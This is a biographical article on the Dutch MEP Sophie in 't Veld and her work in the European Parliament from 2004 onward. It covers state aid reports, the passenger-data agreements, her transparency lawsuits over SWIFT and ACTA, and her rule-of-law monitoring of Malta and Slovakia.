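# Sophie in 't Veld: her career as a Dutch Member of the European Parliament, 2004–2024

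## Education, early career and first term in Parliament, 1982–2009

Sophie in 't Veld is a Dutch politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2004 to July 2024. She won her seat four times for Democrats 66 (D66), a social-liberal and pro-European party, and left D66 in 2023 for Volt, a European federalist party. She is best known for her work on privacy, civil liberties and the rule of law, although she started with competition policy.

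The European Parliament is the elected assembly of the European Union (EU). Citizens have voted directly for its members, the MEPs, every five years since 1979, according to *Profiel Lid Europees Parlement*, the party D66's 2024 guide for would-be candidates. MEPs make law together with the Council, where national ministers sit, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a law. In 2004 MEPs had an equal say with ministers on many subjects, such as the internal market, but the Council only had to consult them on others, including much of police and justice policy.

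In 't Veld joined the Parliament's liberal group, the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe (ALDE). Political groups are alliances of like-minded parties from several countries, and they share out committee seats, reports and speaking time. Most of the detailed work happens in specialised committees. For each file, the responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's text and seeks a majority for it. The other groups name shadow rapporteurs. The European Parliament's *Sophia in 't Veld* page describes their task, for committee opinions, as following progress and negotiating compromise texts. An MEP from a small party can therefore have real influence if the group assigns them an important file.

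The Netherlands is a single constituency in European elections. Each party submits a ranked list, and each voter chooses one candidate from one list. Parties receive seats in proportion to the votes for their lists. The seats go to candidates in list order, unless someone lower on the list wins enough personal votes to move ahead. When a party expects only one seat, its choice of lead candidate nearly determines who will become its MEP.

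D66, founded in 1966 to reform Dutch democracy, combined demands such as referendums and directly elected office-holders with social liberalism and strong support for European integration. In 2004 it was the smallest partner in Jan Peter Balkenende's centre-right Dutch government.

### From Leiden to the Committee of the Regions

In 't Veld studied history at Leiden University from 1982 to 1991, specialising in the Middle Ages, and began working as a freelance translator towards the end of her studies. In 1993 she took a postgraduate course in management and public administration at the Bestuursacademie Randstad, a training college for Dutch public servants, alongside a traineeship in the economic affairs department of Gouda council. These dates come from the CV printed with van Schie and Rademakers's *De vele dimensies van Europa* (2013), an interview with her in a Dutch public administration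 magazine. In the interview, she said the course taught her how organisations work and how to draw up a budget. She also advised students to take traineeships, as long as they were not used as a "copying slave".

In 't Veld came to politics through friends in Delft, many of whom belonged to D66. She had not thought about being politically active until she joined the party. The Irish Times reports that she signed up in her twenties, after a few drinks in the pub. By 1993, the year she turned thirty, she sat on the executive of the party's Delft branch and helped its group on the town council. She then carried out research assignments for the Dutch lower house, and in 1994 she took a job in Brussels as assistant to Johanna Boogerd-Quaak, an MEP for D66.

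The published CVs differ on how long that job lasted. *Sophie (Sophia) in 't Veld, MEP*, a CV on the website of the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints office, lists her as advising an MEP in 1994 only, while van Schie and Rademakers give 1994 to 1996. The longer period is more likely because it leaves no gap before her next post and fits the Irish Times's description of several years in an MEP's office.

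From 1996 to June 2004, In 't Veld was secretary-general of the liberal group in the Committee of the Regions, an EU body separate from the Parliament and its committees. Its members are mayors, councillors and regional politicians. The Commission and the Council must consult it on proposals that affect local and regional government, but they need not follow its advice. The members belong to political groups much as MEPs do, and In 't Veld, as an official, ran the liberal group's staff.

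In 't Veld passed the competitive examination for EU officials in 2000, as a 2026 interview with her in Montessori Magazine also records. In the same year she became chair of D66's Belgian section, an unpaid party post that she held until 2003. For those three years she could pursue either a civil service or political career, since the examination qualified her for a permanent EU post and the chair gave her a base among the party members who lived closest to the European institutions.

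In 't Veld, who had worked as both an official and a politician, later told van Schie and Rademakers that politicians have to let go of nuances, leave details to officials, set out differences sharply and get over failures quickly. She added that it took her some time to find out she was better suited to politics. But she rejected the textbook division in which politicians make policy and officials carry it out. In her view, senior officials have a good deal of political influence, and too strict a separation leads to misunderstanding and poor execution. She preferred Brussels to The Hague on this point because Dutch members of parliament had almost no direct contact with civil servants. In Brussels such contact was welcome, since officials had the technical knowledge and could quickly tell an MEP what was going on in a file.

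### The 2004 election and five years alone

D66 put In 't Veld at the head of its list for the European election of June 2004. The party took a little over 4 per cent of the vote and won one of the 27 Dutch seats, down from two in 1999. She took up the seat on 20 July 2004 and remained the only D66 MEP until the next election, in 2009.

In January 2007, In 't Veld had a full seat on one of the Parliament's twenty committees, Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON), according to its list of full committee members (European Parliament, 2007). The VVD, the more conservative of the two Dutch liberal parties, also belonged to ALDE, and its four MEPs had full seats on the committees for budgets, budgetary control, the environment, the internal market and civil liberties. In 't Veld led the D66 delegation because she was its only member. She had no party colleague to share the work with or to argue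 with over the party line, and she was the only D66 MEP voters could turn to on any subject, including farming and fisheries.

Her influence therefore depended on people from other parties and countries. In 2013 she described the job as collecting as much support as possible for an idea, which requires an MEP to seek consensus but also, at some point, to stand firm. She said that Dutch politicians need few words to understand each other, whereas in the Parliament every example has to make sense to people from other countries. She thought that an MEP represents all European citizens, and did not regard herself as an ambassador for the Netherlands.

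### State aid

She received her first large file within eight weeks. On 13 September 2004, the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON) made her rapporteur on state aid for public services, according to *State aid in the form of public service compensation* on Parltrack, an independent record of the Parliament's procedures.

EU law restricts state aid, meaning subsidies that favour particular firms and can distort competition. Governments must normally notify the Commission of such aid and wait for approval. It can be hard to tell whether a payment for a public service counts as state aid. If a council pays a bus company to run a route to a village with too few people to make it profitable, the payment may give the company an unfair advantage over other bus companies, or it may just be the price of a service the council has ordered.

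In July 2003 the EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Altmark*, a case about a German bus operator. It ruled that some payments of this kind are compensation, not state aid, and so do not need the Commission's approval. If a council had not put the service out to open tender, the payment could cover only what a typical, well-run company would need to provide it, plus a reasonable profit. This left councils unsure which of their payments met the test. The Commission then proposed to exempt several kinds of compensation from notification, and asked for views on where to set the limits.

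In 't Veld's report was the Parliament's answer. It was an own-initiative report, which states a position and binds nobody. The official summary, the European Parliament's *State aid in the form of public service compensation* (2005), sets out what MEPs asked for:

| Question | Commission's plan | Parliament's position |
|---|---|---|
| Small providers | Exempt, with "small" left open | Exempt if turnover is under €50 million and annual compensation under €15 million |
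| Transport to islands and remote areas | Exempt sea links to islands with fewer than 100,000 passengers a year | Exempt land, sea and air links with fewer than 300,000 |
| Hospitals and social housing | Exempt, subject to criteria | Exempt only after the member state has reported in detail on these sectors |
| Duration of the framework | Until the end of 2007 | Four years |

MEPs also asked the Commission for a benchmarking exercise to show what a "typical" well-run company's costs would be in practice. They favoured generous rules for small providers and remote places, but wanted stricter rules than the Commission did for hospitals and housing, where they warned that extensive aid could distort competition.

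That strictness lost her support. ECON adopted the report on 2 February 2005 with ten abstentions, a number that *Sophia in't Veld report calls on Commission to fine-tune its proposals* (2005), an article from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, described as relatively high. The Council of European Municipalities and Regions, an association of local authorities, then objected that her changes defeated the whole purpose of the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe's *Sophia in't Veld's report brings in “unnecessary bureaucracy”, says CEMR* (2005) reported the complaint on the day of the plenary debate, along with calls from service operators and public service unions to return to the spirit of the original. The critics had a point about hospitals and housing, since her version required a national report before any exemption, a step the Commission had not planned. The local authorities'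 objection must have put her in an odd position, because she had just spent eight years working for local and regional politicians.

By Parltrack's count, ALDE cast 77 votes in the full Parliament's final ballot on 22 February and the centre-right group cast 234. Their combined 311 votes out of 643 were just short of a majority. Earlier that day, the Socialists, the Greens and the radical left had backed five amendments that failed by between 46 and 80 votes. But most Socialists supported the report in the end, and it passed by 478 votes to 155, with 10 abstentions.

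French and Belgian Socialists objected that the text sent the Commission the wrong signal about local public services, Agence Europe (2005) reported the next day. The French Socialist Gilles Savary dismissed the vote as empty and wanted a framework directive, a general EU law on public services, instead, according to Agence Europe's *Strong reaction to in't Veld Report* (2005). He opposed the whole approach of adjusting competition rules, so no choice of thresholds could have satisfied him.

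In July 2005 the Commission adopted its package, presented by Competition Commissioner Neelie Kroes. It allowed governments to compensate small-scale public services, hospitals and social housing without notifying the Commission (*Neelie Kroes presenteert hervormingen in regelgeving voor staatssteun voor openbare diensten*, 2005). The legal text, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 November 2005 on the application of Article 86(2)* (2005), stayed in force until 2012. The Commission had planned all three exemptions before the Parliament voted, so In 't Veld should not be credited with them. However, as a newcomer without party colleagues, she did carry a disputed text through the Parliament by a margin of three to one.

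ECON gave her a second report on state aid, this time for innovation. She argued that governments should use such aid as an exception, to correct imbalances that ordinary policy cannot. The European Parliament's *Aid for innovation* (2006) summary adds that aid should bring measurable added value to the firms that receive it and also benefit the wider economy. The full Parliament adopted the report on 27 April 2006 by a clear majority, and Agence Europe (2006) called its approach "somewhat restrictive". In both reports, she accepted public money where the market fails to provide something and asked governments to justify it.

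### Secularism and party reform

Outside her committee work, In 't Veld founded the Parliament's Platform for Secularism in Politics, a forum for MEPs who want to keep religion and government apart. She explained her reasoning in a 2011 speech, reproduced in the National Secular Society's profile *Sophie in 't Veld MEP*. She argued that freedom of religion is a right of individuals, but that in practice governments often treat it as a right of religious groups to exemptions from the law. In her view, this makes society a permanent trade-off between collective interests, with more potential for conflict. She criticised the EU's "Intercultural dialogue" on this ground and wanted EU foreign policy to promote secular democracy first, as the best protection for both believers and non-believers.

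The argument is strongest where group privileges harm people inside the group, and she emphasised the harm to women in particular. It is weaker as an account of the right to religious freedom, because Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the practice of religion in community with others as well as alone. The British society, which campaigns for the separation of religion and state, named her Secularist of the Year in 2011.

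Within D66 she took part in Opschudding ("Commotion"), a movement of members who wanted to reform the party from the inside.

### When she joined the civil liberties committee

On 13 June 2005, the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) made in 't Veld rapporteur for an agreement with Canada on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. She was writing reports for LIBE four years before 2009, the year usually given for her joining it.

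The explanation is that committees have substitutes as well as full members. Substitutes may speak, take on reports and vote when a full member of their group is absent. In 't Veld's *Report on the proposal for a Council decision* (2005) lists her among the eight substitutes present at LIBE's vote on 4 July 2005. It separately lists two other MEPs who were standing in under a special rule, so she held a regular substitute's seat. She was still not a full member in January 2007, when the European Parliament list placed her under ECON alone and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert of the VVD was the only Dutch member among ALDE's ten in LIBE. In 't Veld was therefore a LIBE substitute by the summer of 2005 at the latest, and 2009 must be the year she became a full member.

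## Privacy, court cases and leadership of the D66 delegation, 2005–2019

The Canadian agreement was the first of several on passenger name records (PNR) that In 't Veld handled for the Parliament. The agreement the EU signed with Australia in 2008 covered 19 categories of this booking data, including names, addresses and credit card details, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs criticise PNR agreement signed with Australia* (2008). *EU-Australia agreement on travel data transfers adopted by EP*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, also lists phone numbers, meal preferences and IP addresses. Meal preferences can be sensitive because a kosher or halal order suggests a passenger's religion.

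The United States, Canada and Australia wanted the data before a plane landed, so that border officers could decide whom to question. Officers can compare the names with watch lists, or look for travel patterns that point to suspects the police do not yet know. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US law required airlines to hand over the records. But EU law restricted the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection, so an airline that complied with US law risked a lawsuit in Europe. The PNR agreements were meant to remove that risk.

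US border officials fed the records into the Automated Targeting System, a data-mining program that produced a "risk assessment" for tens of millions of travellers. MEPs knew nothing of the system until the US government published a notice about it in November 2006, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, later filed on In 't Veld's behalf. A month after the notice, Justice Commissioner Franco Frattini told the Parliament that the Americans were breaking their commitments on European data.

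### The Parliament's veto

At first MEPs could do little about any of this. Ministers had to consult them on the 2005 agreement with Canada, but concluded it two weeks after LIBE's vote. The Parliament challenged the first US agreement at the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled it in May 2006, but only because the EU had used its internal market powers for a security matter. The court did not rule on privacy. The EU then made its next agreements under its police cooperation rules, which gave MEPs even less say.

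The Council concluded the 2008 agreement with Australia on airline passengers' personal data without consulting or even informing the Parliament. *Vraagtekens bij akkoord met Australië over persoonsgegevens luchtvaartpassagiers* summarises the report In 't Veld wrote in response, in which she complained that the procedure lacked democratic legitimacy. MEPs adopted the report by 610 votes to 29, with 47 abstentions, but it had no legal effect.

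After the Lisbon Treaty took effect on 1 December 2009, the Council could no longer conclude such an agreement without the Parliament's consent. MEPs could not amend the text, but they could reject it, and in February 2010 they rejected an agreement on bank data with the United States. In May 2010 they postponed their votes on the existing PNR agreements with the United States and Australia, which therefore applied only provisionally, as *Raad geeft goedkeuring aan overeenkomst EU-Australië over passagiersnamen* explains. The Commission then negotiated new agreements with both governments.

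In 't Veld was rapporteur for both new agreements, and she recommended a different vote on each.

| | Australia, October 2011 | United States, April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Her recommendation | Consent | Refusal |
| Permitted uses | Terrorism and serious transnational crime | The same, plus uses she considered too vague, such as customs and public health |
| Storage | 5.5 years | Up to 15 years, with names masked after six months |
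| Votes for | 463 | 409 |
| Votes against | 96 | 226 |
| Abstentions | 11 | 33 |

She had doubts about the Australian agreement too. In the debate, she called its narrower list of purposes a very important achievement, but said that governments had shown the need for mass collection "only partially and not sufficiently", according to *Parliament approves deal on air passenger data transfers to Australia*. She told MEPs who planned to vote against or abstain that she shared most of their concerns (European Parliament, 2011). Parliament rejected the radical left's proposal to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with the treaties.

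In Greens/EFA's *Data privacy (PNR)*, the Greens' home affairs spokesman, Jan Philipp Albrecht, accused Liberal and Socialist MEPs of "gross hypocrisy" after LIBE backed the agreement. He objected to the storage period and weak safeguards against profiling. His charge of inconsistency had some merit, since both agreements let a foreign government collect data on every passenger, suspect or not. In 't Veld's different recommendations make sense only if limits on purpose and storage can make such collection acceptable.

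### Outvoted on the American agreement

Casert (2012) reported in *EU Parliament backs US passenger data deal* that the majority in the Parliament argued the US agreement improved enough on the 2007 one it would replace, which MEPs had criticised as too lax. In a statement carried in PR Newswire's *European Parliament Approves Passenger Name Record Agreement with the United States* (2012), Home Affairs Commissioner Cecilia Malmström claimed that the new agreement gave citizens stronger privacy protection and airlines more legal certainty, while meeting US security needs. Officials also told the Associated Press that passenger records helped to catch murderers and drug traffickers as well as terrorists.

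If Parliament had rejected the new agreement, the 2007 agreement would have stayed provisionally in force while the Commission renegotiated, according to EDRi's *First vote in the EP on PNR Agreement with the USA* (2012). In 't Veld said the United States had made clear that it would respond by suspending visa-free travel for EU citizens. But the Department of Homeland Security had told Congress that an agreement was crucial to protect airlines from lawsuits, so MEPs had some leverage if they were willing to risk a dispute over visas.

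In 't Veld thought they should take the risk. According to a Council of the European Union record (2012), she insisted at the end of the debate that fundamental rights were not negotiable and warned that the agreement could set a precedent for other countries. Two-thirds of the ALDE members who voted opposed the agreement, as Liberal Democrat Voice's *European Parliament votes through new agreement on transfer of air passenger data* reported, but most of the Parliament did not follow them. MEPs again declined to ask the Court for an opinion.

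In 't Veld then took her name off the report. According to Travel Weekly's *Europe approves passenger data deal with the US*, she said that the decision did not reflect her recommendation and that nine years of negotiation with a close ally had produced only "reluctant support from a divided House".

### The Court's opinion on Canada

She was also rapporteur when a new agreement with Canada reached the Parliament in 2014. This time a majority of MEPs agreed, on 25 November, to ask the Court whether the agreement was compatible with the treaties and with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights.

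The judges replied in Opinion 1/15, on 26 July 2017, that the EU could not conclude the agreement in its existing form. They accepted that Canada could receive data on all passengers to check them at the border, but ruled out the transfer of sensitive data, such as data revealing religion, without a precise and particularly solid justification. Canada could use the data during a passenger's stay only if new circumstances justified it, and normally only after a court or independent body had approved. The agreement had allowed Canada to keep all passengers' data for five years, but the judges ruled that once passengers had left, it could keep data only on those who presented a risk according to objective evidence.

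The Court's opinion supported much of what In 't Veld had argued about storage and safeguards. But the judges did not object to collecting data on people not under suspicion, which was the principle governments cared about most. The EU and Canada had to renegotiate their agreement. The US and Australian agreements, on which MEPs had twice refused to consult the Court, stayed in force.

### Her own records in the United States

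US officials had repeatedly said that people of any nationality could use the American Freedom of Information Act to see the travel data held on them. In 't Veld tried this on 17 October 2007, when her lawyers asked the Department of Homeland Security and its border agency for all their records on her, and asked the FBI whether she was on the terrorist watch list. They later sent requests to the State Department and the airport security agency.

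Homeland Security replied in March 2008 that it had searched thoroughly and found nothing. She appealed, and in June it conceded that the border agency might have records. She sued on 1 July. Nine days later, according to EFF's *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendant Department of Homeland Security's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2008), the department announced that it had found 28 pages from the border agency, which it sent with some passages blacked out. The department also released parts of another 30 pages from a database of departures.

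In 't Veld dropped her claims against the State Department and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, after they explained their answers. She also did not contest the blacked-out passages, so the remaining question was whether Homeland Security had searched properly. Her expert witness, Edward Hasbrouck, who had worked with airline booking systems for years, pointed out that these systems cannot store the apostrophe and spaces in her surname. An airline clerk might enter her as "Intveld", or as "Veld" with the rest attached to her first name, and a search for one spelling would miss the others.

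The department answered with a statement from David Dodson, an official who had searched for four versions of the surname and two passport numbers. He had found eight pages of PNR data and 20 pages of other records. On 15 December 2008 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the department in *In 't Veld v. Department of Homeland Security*. She wrote that Hasbrouck had wrongly assumed that the government's databases worked like those of the airlines. Under US law, an agency also has to prove only that its search was reasonable, even if other documents may exist.

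In 't Veld lost the case but got 58 pages, many or all of them incomplete, from a department that had first told her it had none. The judge did not rule on whether the United States was treating European passengers' data lawfully. The case showed how hard it was to use the right of access on which US officials relied, since an MEP with specialist lawyers had needed nine months and a lawsuit to see anything.

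### The legal opinion on SWIFT

Her next case concerned a legal opinion she had already read. The Council's lawyers wrote it in 2009, when the EU was preparing to negotiate an agreement on US access to SWIFT data. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks, and the US Treasury searched them for signs of terrorist financing. The opinion covered the agreement's legal basis, the treaty article that would give the EU power to act. The choice of article mattered to MEPs because it also determines whether the Parliament has a say.

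In 't Veld had seen the opinion as an MEP but wanted the public to be able to read it. She requested it on 28 July 2009 under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. The Council refused in September. When she asked it to reconsider, it released the introduction, four paragraphs and one other sentence. It argued that releasing the rest would weaken the EU's position in the talks and expose confidential legal advice. She brought a case before the EU's General Court on 31 December.

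On 4 May 2012, the General Court of the European Union ruled partly in her favour in *Sophie in 't Veld v Council of the European Union*. The Council could withhold passages about the specific content of the agreement or the negotiating instructions, because these might reveal what the EU hoped to achieve. It could not withhold the legal discussion simply because the EU's institutions disagreed about it. Their disagreement was already public, since the Parliament had mentioned it in a resolution.

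The Council appealed with the Commission's support, while the Parliament supported In 't Veld. On 3 July 2014 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal and ordered the Council to pay her costs. Its judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Council v In 't Veld* (2014), applied a test from an earlier case to the release of legal advice:

1. The Council must check that the document really contains legal advice.
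2. It must examine whether release would harm its interest in receiving "frank, objective and comprehensive advice". The risk has to be reasonably foreseeable, and a purely hypothetical one does not count.
3. If there is such a risk, it must still consider whether a stronger public interest justifies release.

The Council failed at the second step because it had given no evidence of harm. It had wanted a less strict test for international negotiations than for lawmaking, but the judges held that all three steps apply to both. The exception for international relations leaves institutions more discretion and does not require them to weigh the public interest, but they must still explain how releasing a document would cause actual harm.

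In 't Veld called the ruling "a great victory". Darbishire and Bartlett (2014), of the campaign group Access Info Europe, described a leaked memo in which Council officials admitted it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to prove such harm. In *European Court Supports Disclosure of Document* (2014), the law professor Steve Peers said that the judgment could in principle open up debate about the legality of planned treaties, but that the Court had not made the release of legal advice automatic.

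The ruling did not immediately give her the legal opinion. Agence Europe's *Sophie in't Veld wins her case against Council over SWIFT* (2014) reported that the Council had to re-examine her request. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, later listed the opinion as declassified. According to the legal scholar Elaine Fahey, the Council's lawyers had suggested that the agreement's original legal basis was flawed. This information would have been useful to the public in the winter of 2009, when the Parliament was deciding whether to reject the original agreement, but by 2014 a revised one had been in force for almost four years.

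### The ACTA documents

In 't Veld was much less successful against the Commission. At the end of 2008 she asked for all the documents on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a planned treaty on enforcing copyright, patents and trademarks that the EU was negotiating with the United States, Japan and other countries. On 4 May 2010 the Commission refused to give her full access, and she challenged that decision in the General Court.

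The Court ruled on 19 March 2013. According to Boek9's *Beperkte toegang tot documenten betreffende onderhandelingen ACTA* (2013), in 't Veld won access to two of about fifty documents and to a few blacked-out passages in three others. One was a list of questions for discussion. The other was a general description of EU intellectual property law and the internet, as extracts in IE-Forum's *Gerecht EU* (2013) show.

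The documents on the negotiations themselves stayed secret. *European Court Backs Confidentiality for Trade Talks* (2013) reported that they included the parties' negotiating positions, the Commission's assessments of other countries' proposals, comments on criminal penalties and the negotiators' daily emails. The judges accepted that publishing these without the other parties' agreement would damage the mutual trust the talks depended on.

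Her lawyer, Onno Brouwer, complained that the Court had put "diplomacy above democracy". In 't Veld announced that she would make transparency a key issue in her 2014 election campaign, according to Ermert (2013), in *European Court Upholds Confidentiality In International Treaty Talks*. But the ruling is compatible with the SWIFT judgments, which also kept the EU's negotiating aims confidential. She won the SWIFT case because most of what she wanted was a legal argument among EU institutions, whereas the ACTA papers were largely about the bargaining. The Parliament had rejected ACTA in July 2012, before the ruling.

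### From one seat to four

D66 grew quickly in these years, and In 't Veld headed its list at each European election. In June 2009 the party won 11.3 per cent of the vote and three of the 25 Dutch seats. In May 2014 it came first with 15.5 per cent and took four of 26 seats, although the Christian Democrats, with slightly fewer votes, took five because of the rules for distributing leftover seats.

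After five years as D66's only MEP, she led a delegation from 2009, when Marietje Schaake and Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy joined her. Matthijs van Miltenburg followed in 2014. They could divide up the committees, so she could specialise. She moved from full member to substitute on the economic affairs committee and became a full member of LIBE, where she was a vice-chair from 2009 to 2014. A vice-chair presides over meetings when the chair is away and helps to plan the committee's work. *SophiaInTVeld*, a profile by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, records that she also joined the women's rights committee and the delegation for relations with Turkey's parliament.

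A delegation leader represents the party's MEPs within their political group, helps them get good reports and committee seats, and keeps in touch with the party at home. In 't Veld also sat on ALDE's bureau, which prepares the group's decisions, and was one of the group's vice-chairs from 2014 to 2019. This meant working closely with the VVD, D66's rival for Dutch voters. EUobserver's *Dutch parties dress in same colours at EU level* describes a speech in which she tried to set D66 apart from the VVD and Labour, then in government together, by calling for a new EU treaty instead of their "cosmetic changes".

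### Data protection and pensions

As ALDE's shadow rapporteur, In 't Veld helped negotiate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016. It gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to see and correct it, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The rapporteur, Albrecht, the Green who had attacked the Liberals over Australia, led the Parliament's negotiators, while In 't Veld spoke for one group among several. Her part was therefore smaller than in the PNR agreements, although the GDPR was a far broader law.

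She was the economic affairs committee's rapporteur for the pan-European personal pension product, a voluntary pension that savers can keep paying into when they move to another EU country. She negotiated the Parliament's position with the Council, and MEPs approved the result in April 2019. The law capped the yearly costs of the basic version at 1 per cent of the savings. The cap protected savers but left providers little margin, and very few have offered the product. A Dutch association of pension specialists gave her an award for her work in 2018, according to IAPP's *Sophie in 't Veld*.

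### The Five Star Movement and Martin Selmayr

In January 2017 In 't Veld and ALDE's chair, Guy Verhofstadt, tried to bring Italy's Five Star Movement into the group. Its 17 MEPs would have made ALDE the third-largest group in the Parliament while Verhofstadt was standing for the Parliament's presidency. But Five Star was a populist party that wanted a referendum on the euro, and ALDE was among the most pro-European groups. Five Star's members approved the move in an online vote, but ALDE's MEPs revolted and Verhofstadt called it off the same day. In 't Veld had spent years presenting D66 as a committed pro-European party, so it was a strange alliance for her to seek. The most plausible reason is the extra influence it would have given the group.

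At a single meeting on 21 February 2018, the Commission promoted Martin Selmayr, President Jean-Claude Juncker's chief of staff, to deputy secretary-general and then to secretary-general, its highest official. In 't Veld led the protests in the Parliament and said that the appointment destroyed the EU's credibility. She objected to the example it set as much as to the procedure, because the Commission was telling national governments to follow proper rules for public appointments. In April MEPs criticised the appointment as "coup-like", but did not demand that Selmayr resign. The European Ombudsman found four instances of maladministration that September. Selmayr kept the post until the summer of 2019.

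## Rule-of-law monitoring and the spyware inquiry, 2015–2024

From 2015, In 't Veld spent much of her time monitoring whether national governments respected the rule of law. Before joining the EU, a country must show that it has a stable democracy, independent courts and protection for minorities. After it joins, the EU has far fewer ways to enforce those standards. MEPs call this the Copenhagen dilemma, after the city where the member states agreed the entry criteria in 1993. The problem became urgent when governments in Hungary, from 2010, and Poland, from 2015, weakened the independence of their courts.

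Article 7 of the EU treaty provides a sanction, but governments have to impose it on one of their own. Four-fifths of the member states must agree before the Council can declare a "clear risk of a serious breach" of EU values. Declaring a serious and persistent breach requires the agreement of every government except the accused one. Only then can ministers suspend the country's rights, including its vote in the Council. Two accused governments can therefore block sanctions against each other, as Hungary promised to do for Poland.

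### The mechanism of 2016

In 't Veld became rapporteur for a legislative initiative report, with which MEPs ask the Commission to propose something. The Commission may refuse, but has to give reasons. She wanted a pact between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which would need no change to the treaties. The European Parliament's *EU mechanism on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights* (2016) sets out how it would work each year:

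1. A panel of independent experts would assess every member state. Each national parliament would name one senior judge no longer in active service, and the European Parliament would choose ten more experts by a two-thirds majority. With 28 member states, that made 38 people.
2. Each expert would judge every country separately and anonymously, on the same criteria. These included the separation of powers, media freedom, corruption, fair trials, equality before the law and state surveillance.
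3. The Commission would publish an annual report based on the panel's draft, with recommendations for each country.
4. MEPs would debate it with members of national parliaments, and ministers would hold their own debate in the Council.
5. If a country fell short, the Commission would start talks with it at once. If the panel found grounds for Article 7, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission would each have to discuss the case without delay and publish a reasoned decision.

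The last step would have stopped the governments from leaving a case off the agenda for years, though they would have kept their veto. The panel would also have assessed the EU institutions.

In the debate on 25 October 2016, In 't Veld said the Commission's existing procedure, which it was using for the first time against Poland, was driven by crises. She wanted permanent checks on all countries. Kazimierz Ujazdowski, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, called her plan arbitrary supervision without a legal basis and proposed an annual conference instead, according to the European Parliament's *Utworzenie unijnego mechanizmu dotyczącego demokracji, praworządności i praw podstawowych* (2016). He also warned of partisan readings of "the rule of law". She answered that the same evidence-based test would apply to every country. That addresses the concern about singling out countries,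 but criteria such as "the impartial nature of the State" would still have left the experts much room for interpretation.

Frans Timmermans, the Commission's first vice-president, raised the more consequential objections. He doubted that an expert panel would be legitimate or accountable, and thought a long debate about new mechanisms was the last thing the EU needed. In 't Veld reminded him that he had called for a rule-of-law mechanism when he was Dutch foreign minister.

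MEPs adopted her report by 405 votes to 171, with 39 abstentions. According to Parltrack, three Dutch members of her group abstained, presumably the three from the VVD. In December, Timmermans's office repeated his doubts about feasibility in a letter to the European Movement, a pro-European association (European Commission, 2016). MEPs had asked the Commission to make a proposal by September 2017. It did not, and they formally expressed their regret the following year, European Interest reported.

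A new Commission under Ursula von der Leyen began publishing an annual Rule of Law Report in September 2020. It told MEPs that its approach took "due account" of their proposal, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on ongoing hearings* (2020). The two differ considerably:

| | Proposal of 2016 | Annual report since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
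| Countries | All member states | All member states |
| Who assesses | Independent panel, then Commission | Commission, after consultation |
| Subjects | Democracy, rule of law and fundamental rights | Courts, corruption, media, and checks and balances |
| Recommendations | From the start | Since 2022 |
| EU institutions | Included | No separate chapter |
| Consequences | Talks, or a compulsory decision on Article 7 | None automatic |

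In its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* on the first report, the Commission defended leaving out the panel, arguing that it had to take responsibility for its own assessment. In 't Veld therefore got the regular review of every country, but without the parts that would have put pressure on governments. The EU did gain a stronger instrument in 2021, a regulation that lets it withhold money when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. In 't Veld's 2016 report had mentioned suspending funds only as an option for a future treaty change.

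### The Monitoring Group

While the Commission hesitated, the murders of two journalists prompted MEPs to start monitoring countries themselves. Daphne Caruana Galizia, who wrote about corruption in Malta's government, died in a car bombing in October 2017. In February 2018 a gunman in Slovakia shot Ján Kuciak, who investigated fraud and its links to politics, and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová.

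LIBE set up the Rule of Law Monitoring Group that June, with In 't Veld as chair, to support the search for justice in both countries, according to The Slovak Spectator (2018). In September 2019 the committee broadened the group's mandate to cover democracy, corruption and fundamental rights throughout the EU. The European Federation of Journalists welcomed the group's new powers to organise hearings and missions and to suggest resolutions (EFJ, *European Parliament*, 2019).

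By 2024 the group had fourteen members, two from each of the Parliament's seven political groups. It questioned ministers, judges, journalists and campaigners, usually in private. It also visited countries and sent governments written questions, and it published much of the correspondence. During the pandemic it met online every week to follow the effects of emergency measures.

In 't Veld set out the group's strengths and weaknesses in her *End of Mandate 2019-2024 Activity report* (2024). She thought it worked best when the same few MEPs followed a country for years, through several governments. Sessions on general themes attracted less interest. The group had no power to summon anyone, and by 2024 some governments were ignoring its questions or declining invitations. One government refused to meet the group's members even when they visited the capital. The group also ran short of meeting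 rooms and interpreters.

The report has chapters on nine countries but none on Hungary, which the Parliament was already following through the Article 7 procedure it had started in 2018.

At the group's meeting on Slovenia in March 2021, Prime Minister Janez Janša insisted on showing a video about the Slovenian media. When In 't Veld, as chair, declined, he accused her of censorship and left the online session. After a change of government, In 't Veld reported a much more productive discussion in October 2022, when two Slovenian ministers explained their plans for the courts and public media.

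### Malta and Slovakia

MEPs had visited Malta and Slovakia before the group existed. The group held a hearing in July 2018 and visited both countries that September. In 't Veld said afterwards, "The situation in Malta is worse than I could have imagined," according to the ALDE Party's *EP calls on Malta and Slovakia to protect journalists*.

She then became rapporteur for a resolution, which the Parliament adopted on 28 March 2019 by 398 votes to 85, with 69 abstentions. According to Parltrack's *Resolution on the situation of the rule of law*, MEPs wanted Malta to hold an independent public inquiry into whether the state could have prevented the murder, and to investigate links between senior officials and a Dubai company called 17 Black. They also told the government to ensure that the libel suits Caruana Galizia's family had inherited were withdrawn. They asked Slovak investigators to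 examine possible political links to the killings, and wanted Slovakia to use open procedures for choosing constitutional judges and the chief of police.

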